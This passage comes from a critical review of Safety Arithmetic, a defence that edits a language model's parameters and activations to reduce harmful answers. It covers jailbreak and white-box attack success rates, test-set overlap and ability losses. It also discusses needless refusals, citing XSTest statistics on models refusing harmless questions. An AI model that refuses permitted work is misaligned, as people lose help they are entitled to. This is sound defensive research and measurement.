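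Because the starting rates were high, the paper should also have compared Safety Arithmetic with a simpler defence, such as a short instruction telling the model to be a safe assistant and refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested such an instruction on Llama-2 under six jailbreak techniques, and it cut harmful answers from 13.5% to 4.5%, a reduction of two-thirds. Safety Arithmetic achieved about the same proportional reduction on AdvBench, but the two tests used different prompts and judges, so this does not show that the methods are equally good.

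### Training questions in the test

Hazra and colleagues trained the harmful copy on all the questions in NicheHazardQA, paired with harmful answers, and also took the roughly 30 questions for the safety vector from that dataset. They then tested the corrected models on all the NicheHazardQA questions. A low rate of harmful answers on this test could therefore mean that the correction suppresses answers to those questions rather than harmful answers in general.

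I would set the NicheHazardQA results aside and rely on the other four sets, where the rates of harmful answers also fell. The overlap does not seem to have given a consistent advantage, since Llama-2 had its largest proportional drop on NicheHazardQA, at 82%, but Mistral had its smallest there.

In one check with other data, the researchers computed the safety vector from the same number of examples in another set, MaliciousInstruct, and tested Llama-2 on AdvBench again. The rate of harmful answers was 7.12%, compared with 6.15% for the original vector and 19.81% with no correction, so the safety vector does not depend heavily on one set of examples. The check did not vary the harm vector, which still came from NicheHazardQA.

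All five sets consist mostly of plain requests, so they provide little evidence about how the method handles people who try to get around a model's training. Yousefpour and colleagues tested untrimmed subtraction, which resembles stage one, against such attempts, using five sets of prompts, most of them crafted jailbreaks. After the subtraction, average attack success was 10.15% for Mistral and 5.75% for Llama 3 8B. This is encouraging for the parameter half of the method, although the test included neither the trimming nor the activation step.

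### Comparisons with other defences

In an appendix, Hazra and colleagues compare Safety Arithmetic with two methods that change how a model chooses each next word. SafeDecoding favours words that are also likely choices for a copy of the model with extra safety training. Self-CD compares the model's word choices with and without an emphasis on safety. It was designed mainly to reduce needless refusals, so it is not an obvious choice for this comparison.

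| Question set | Safety Arithmetic | SafeDecoding | Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 6.15 | 8.21 | 9.56 |
| DangerousQA | 4.50 | 5.08 | 7.13 |
| HarmfulQA | 6.76 | 8.81 | 9.31 |
| NicheHazardQA | 5.69 | 7.33 | 7.98 |
| HEx-PHI | 11.82 | 19.80 | 22.78 |

Safety Arithmetic has the lowest rate of harmful answers on every set, but its lead is large only on HEx-PHI. On DangerousQA, it leads SafeDecoding by about one question. The rates on that set for the two methods it is compared with aren't multiples of 0.5%, so they can't come from one answer to each of 200 questions. The researchers may have averaged several runs or used a different number of questions, and either would make the small differences harder to interpret.

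A later test on newer models was less favourable to Safety Arithmetic. *Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the paper's own new method, also called Soteria, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B in twelve languages. Three of the four researchers behind Safety Arithmetic also worked on this paper. The new method subtracts a harm vector only from the attention heads that matter most for each language. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Soteria changes about 3% of the parameters and does not steer the activations.

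The main test used MultiJail, a set of harmful requests translated into many languages, and GPT-4o judged the answers. In widely used languages such as English and Spanish, untreated Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to about 30–40% of the requests. The rate was 25–30% with Safety Arithmetic, 15–20% with Soteria, and 30–35% with RESTA, Safety Arithmetic's predecessor, which corrects only the parameters. On Qwen 2, Safety Arithmetic lowered the rate from about 28–30% to 20–25%, and Soteria lowered it to 15–20%.

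The gap between Soteria and Safety Arithmetic may be somewhat exaggerated, because researchers presenting a new method have a reason to tune it more carefully than the old one. But these researchers knew how to run Safety Arithmetic, and it still removed only about a fifth of Llama 3.1's harmful answers in those languages. The reductions of two-thirds or more for Llama-2 in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a newer model.

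Hazra and colleagues found that the two stages together gave Llama-2 only modest protection against an attacker with access to the model's parameters. Yousefpour and colleagues found a similar weakness in untrimmed subtraction. When attackers had some access to the model's internals, their attacks succeeded an average of 55.63% of the time against Mistral and 69.59% against Llama 3.

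## Testing for lost ability and needless refusals

A correction strong enough to suppress harmful answers could also damage a model's other abilities or make it refuse harmless questions. Hazra and colleagues tested for both, but did not run every test on every model.

### General ability

Safety Arithmetic tests the two base models on four standard benchmarks. MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and ARC contains school science questions. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most sensible continuation of a short passage. TruthfulQA contains questions that can lead people to repeat a common falsehood. The fine-tuned models are tested only on their own speciality, using either GSM8K's school mathematics problems or HumanEval's short programming problems. Scores are percentages.

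| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| MMLU | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.0 | 60.1 |
| HellaSwag | Llama-2-7B-chat | 78.6 | 77.1 |
| HellaSwag | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| ARC | Llama-2-7B-chat | 53.0 | 51.6 |
| ARC | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.0 | 61.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-2-7B-chat | 45.1 | 61.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 66.6 | 69.7 |
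| GSM8K | WizardMath | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| GSM8K | LlamaMath | 25.6 | 24.7 |
| HumanEval | EvolCodeAlpaca | 29 | 27 |

Hazra and colleagues captioned these results "No degradation in performance is observed", but all nine scores outside TruthfulQA fell, by between 0.9 and 2 percentage points. The code model solved about three fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems, which could easily be chance. But the corrected Llama-2 got roughly 180 more questions wrong on MMLU, which has about 14,000. Both that drop and the fall in all nine scores would be unlikely if the correction did no damage.

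The losses are small, and many developers would accept them for a large gain in safety. But random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the losses are a little bigger than they look. Llama-2 lost about 6% of its score above that level, and Mistral lost about 5%.

Most of the MMLU loss probably comes from correcting the parameters. When Hazra and colleagues applied stage one alone, the score differed from the full method's only in the third decimal place. But MMLU is an easy test of Safe-Align because the model only has to pick one of four options. Steering acts on every token, so small disturbances could build up over a long answer. GSM8K and HumanEval require longer answers, and the losses on them were also small.

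Many newer models reason at length before replying, so their answers are far longer. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) tests SafeInfer on such models. Several of the researchers behind Safety Arithmetic also developed SafeInfer, which adds a safety vector to the activations too. SafeInfer lowered scores by 36.8 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and by 17.2 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper attributes the loss to direct manipulation of the model's internal states. SafeInfer also changes how the model chooses each word, so steering may not account for the whole loss. Even so, Safe-Align could lower a reasoning model's scores by more than a point or two.

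TruthfulQA scores rose instead, by 16.4 points for Llama-2 and 3.1 for Mistral. Hazra and colleagues do not explain this. Their method teaches a model no new facts, so it probably changed which answers the models favoured. Correct answers in TruthfulQA often reject a superstition or a false premise, and a model pushed towards caution might choose them more often. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model's other abilities survived. Averaging the four tests would hide the losses, because Llama-2's mean score rises from about 56% to 59%.

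The edited models have no ability scores at all, so damage remains a possible explanation for their unusually low rates of harmful answers.

### How much of the harm vector to subtract

Hazra and colleagues chose how much of the harm vector to keep by comparing five values of k, the percentage of entries that survive trimming. At k = 0 they subtracted nothing. The attack success rates were:

| Share of entries kept | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
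|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 8.5% | 8% | 6% | 7.5% | 9% |

MMLU scores fell as k rose, and Hazra and colleagues describe the fall as significant, so the subtraction does reduce the model's ability. They set k to 10% because that kept harmful answers low without too large a loss.

The rate for k = 0 matches Llama-2's result on DangerousQA before any correction, and the rate for k = 10 matches its result after stage one alone. If the other three rates come from the same 200 questions, the five rates correspond to 17, 16, 12, 15 and 18 harmful answers. The preference for 10% over 20% then rests on a difference of three answers, which is too small to show that 10% is best even for this model.

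DangerousQA is also one of the five sets on which Hazra and colleagues report their main results. Choosing a setting on a test set tends to make a method look better on that set than it would on new questions. The effect here is probably small, since there were only five values to choose from and harmful answers also became rarer on the other four sets. Comparing five values is still a search over settings, though, and the paper presents the method as needing none. A developer with a different model would have to repeat the comparison, preferably on questions kept apart from the final test.

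If Hazra and colleagues used the same strength at every k, the rise in harmful answers when k exceeds 10% fits the suggestion that the smaller entries cancel the benefit of the larger ones. The smaller entries may encode the style of the harmful examples, or alter parts of the model that its original safety training depends on.

### Needless refusals

Hazra and colleagues measured over-refusal with *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 harmless questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as how best to gut a fish or where to buy a can of coke. It also has 200 unsafe requests for comparison.

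The table gives the share of harmless questions that each model refused, with the number of questions that each percentage implies.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 17.8% (41) | 8.7% (20) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.2% (12) | 5.7% (13) |
| WizardMath | 6.1% (14) | 2.6% (6) |
| LlamaMath | 10.4% (24) | 7.4% (17) |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 7.4% (17) | 5.7% (13) |
| Edited Llama-2 | 16.1% (37) | 16.1% (37) |

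Llama-2's refusals fell by half, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Mistral refused one more question. The code model refused four fewer, which could be noise.

These counts assume a total of 230 questions, because all twelve percentages are whole numbers of questions out of 230 and the full harmless set would give different fractions. Hazra and colleagues define their measure as refusals of "full compliance questions". When Röttger and colleagues tested GPT-4, it complied fully with 229 of the harmless questions and one of the unsafe ones. Hazra and colleagues most likely used those 230 questions. That would leave out 21 harmless questions that GPT-4 had refused at least in part, 14 of them about the private details of fictional characters. It would also count refusing one unsafe request as a mistake. Neither would change the comparison much, but the refusal rates are not directly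 comparable with results on the full set.

The measured refusal rate depends on how researchers count refusals. Röttger and colleagues separate full refusals from partial ones, in which a model objects but still answers. In the same set of answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, human annotators classified 29.6% as full or partial refusals, compared with 26.8% for a search for stock phrases and 16% for GPT-4. A correction that turned full refusals into partial ones could therefore look like a large improvement or a small one, depending on the method.

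XSTest also counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if the answer is wrong or irrelevant. A damaged model could therefore score better by giving poor answers to questions it used to refuse. This is unlikely to explain Llama-2's improvement, because the ability losses are small, but it is another reason to want ability scores for the edited models.

The result for Mistral looks better when compared with the needless refusals that a simple safety instruction can cause. Röttger and colleagues added such an instruction to an earlier version of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Full compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests fell from 64% to 3.5%, but full refusals of the 250 harmless questions rose from 2 to 24, and partial refusals from 2 to 23. Safety Arithmetic left Mistral giving many more harmful answers, but added only one needless refusal. The two tests used different versions of the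 model and different unsafe requests, so the comparison is rough. Still, causing fewer needless refusals may be the method's main advantage over an instruction that takes almost no effort to write.

### Whether both problems can shrink together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-VA* that ordinary steering can reduce harmful answers only by increasing needless refusals, and vice versa. At each layer of a model, they looked for two directions in the activations. The *answer vector* separates requests the model answers from those it refuses, and the *benign vector* separates harmless requests from harmful ones. Across 12 models, the two directions were nearly at right angles.

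A small example shows why this could be a problem. Suppose a model answers whenever an activation's value along the answer vector is above zero. A harmful request has the value 1, so the model wrongly answers it, and a harmless request has the value −1, so the model wrongly refuses it. Steering adds the same number to both values, so it can't correct both mistakes. Subtracting 2 makes the model refuse both requests, and adding 2 makes it answer both.

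Values along two perpendicular vectors can still be related. Height and weight are perpendicular axes on a chart, yet tall people tend to be heavier. The right angle therefore doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' further conclusion that the value along the answer vector carries no information about harm. Safety-trained models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so the two values must be related to some extent. Steering towards refusal might then stop many harmful answers before it affects any harmless ones. A narrower conclusion still holds in this simple picture, which is that a constant push towards refusal can't reduce needless refusals, though it can leave them unchanged.

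Their solution is to change the parameters so that the decision to answer depends on the judgement of harm. Let W be a matrix that produces part of a layer's output from an input x, and let v_a and v_b be the answer and benign vectors. They look for the smallest change Δ that satisfies

x(W + Δ)v_a = (σ_a/σ_b) xWv_b

for every input x. The ratio σ_a/σ_b puts the two directions on the same scale. After the change, a harmless request pushes the model to answer and a harmful one pushes it to refuse. On average, harmful answers fell by 18.5 percentage points and needless refusals by 22, and the models kept about 96% of their ability. Mathematics suffered most, with 91.6% of the GSM8K score preserved. WizardMath kept nearly 99% of its score under Safety Arithmetic, and LlamaMath more than 96%.

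Zhang and colleagues report gains on questions chosen because the original models had handled them wrongly, which leaves more room for improvement than a random sample would. On sets the method had not trained on, including XSTest, the results varied from model to model. The gains still show that both problems can shrink at once, at least on familiar kinds of question.

The argument therefore doesn't rule out what Hazra and colleagues found, because stage one also changes parameters. The effect of this change on an activation depends on the input, so it can push one request towards an answer and another towards a refusal. Results from the edited model are weak evidence that this happened. Its needless refusals did not change after Safe-Align and a subtraction confined to three layers, whereas those of the unedited Llama-2 halved after Safe-Align and a subtraction across all its layers. The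 broad subtraction is the likelier cause of the improvement, but Hazra and colleagues did not measure needless refusals for each stage separately, which would have settled the question.

Steering alone can sometimes reduce harm without adding refusals. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for about a thousand concepts by comparing a model's activations on pairs of contrasting stories. They then gave three models jailbreak prompts while steering them along safety-related directions, and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). At the strongest setting, Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell less, from 0.340 to 0.201, and Gemma 2 9B's barely changed, going from 0.101 to 0.091. Random directions of the same strength lowered Qwen's score to 0.377, so part of its improvement came merely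 from disturbing the activations.

Scherbakov and colleagues also steered the models while they answered 100 ordinary requests. Llama and Gemma refused none of them on safety grounds at any steering strength, and Qwen refused 0.6% at the strongest. This fits the narrower version of the argument, since ordinary requests are presumably far from the point at which a model refuses. The researchers did not run this check on XSTest's questions, which are much closer to that point.

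### Related methods on public models

Hazra and colleagues tested only three fine-tuned models. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested two related methods and one of their own on eight publicly available versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They did not test Safety Arithmetic itself. RESTA, the nearest predecessor of Safety Arithmetic, corrects the parameters. SafetyLock adds safety directions to the activations, as Safe-Align does. Han and Takahashi's method, the Safety Direction Adapter, finds a safety direction in the activations of the original chat model and converts it into a small change to the parameters.

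The table shows average scores out of 100, where higher is better in every column. The score for harmless requests is the percentage that the models answered. The numbers in brackets are the changes from the uncorrected models.

| Method | Resisting harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50.9 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 (+5.8) | 16.2 (−13.8) | 1.1 (−6.2) |
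| RESTA | 56.7 (+5.9) | 31.6 (+1.6) | 6.8 (−0.5) |
| Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 (+8.5) | 27.9 (−2.1) | 7.3 (0.0) |

RESTA and SafetyLock improved safety by almost the same amount, but SafetyLock nearly halved the share of harmless requests that the models answered, while RESTA slightly raised it. These results independently support the idea that a parameter correction can make a fine-tuned model safer without making it more cautious about harmless requests, as Hazra and colleagues found in their three fine-tuned models. They give less reason for confidence in Safe-Align.

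SafetyLock's poor result may be partly due to the strength chosen for it. Han and Takahashi ran RESTA and SafetyLock at one fixed strength each, without tuning either, so SafetyLock might have done less damage at a lower strength. Safe-Align also builds its vector differently and rescales each activation to its original length, which limits how far it can disturb the model.

The ability scores deserve little weight. Each score averages results on MMLU and another set of reasoning problems. An average of 7.3 means the uncorrected models did worse on MMLU than guessing would, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. Han and Takahashi also call the scores a weak measure of side effects in such small models.

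They also tried their own method on larger models, at twice the strength. The score for answering harmless requests fell by 4.4 points in versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 7.6 points in versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen versions also lost 2.5 points of general ability. The extra strength may explain some of these losses, but side effects that look negligible in a small model may be significant in a larger one. Hazra and colleagues tested no models above about 7 billion parameters.

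The choice of examples had a large effect too. Han and Takahashi found their direction by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, including dangerous-looking but harmless questions that models tend to refuse. For two models that had become more likely to refuse harmless requests, they replaced those prompts with everyday instructions. The change in score for answering harmless requests went from −4.8 to +1.2 points in one model and from −4.2 to +4.5 in the other. Safe-Align's vector comes from only about 30 pairs of answers, and Hazra and colleagues did not test how a different set of pairs would affect needless refusals.
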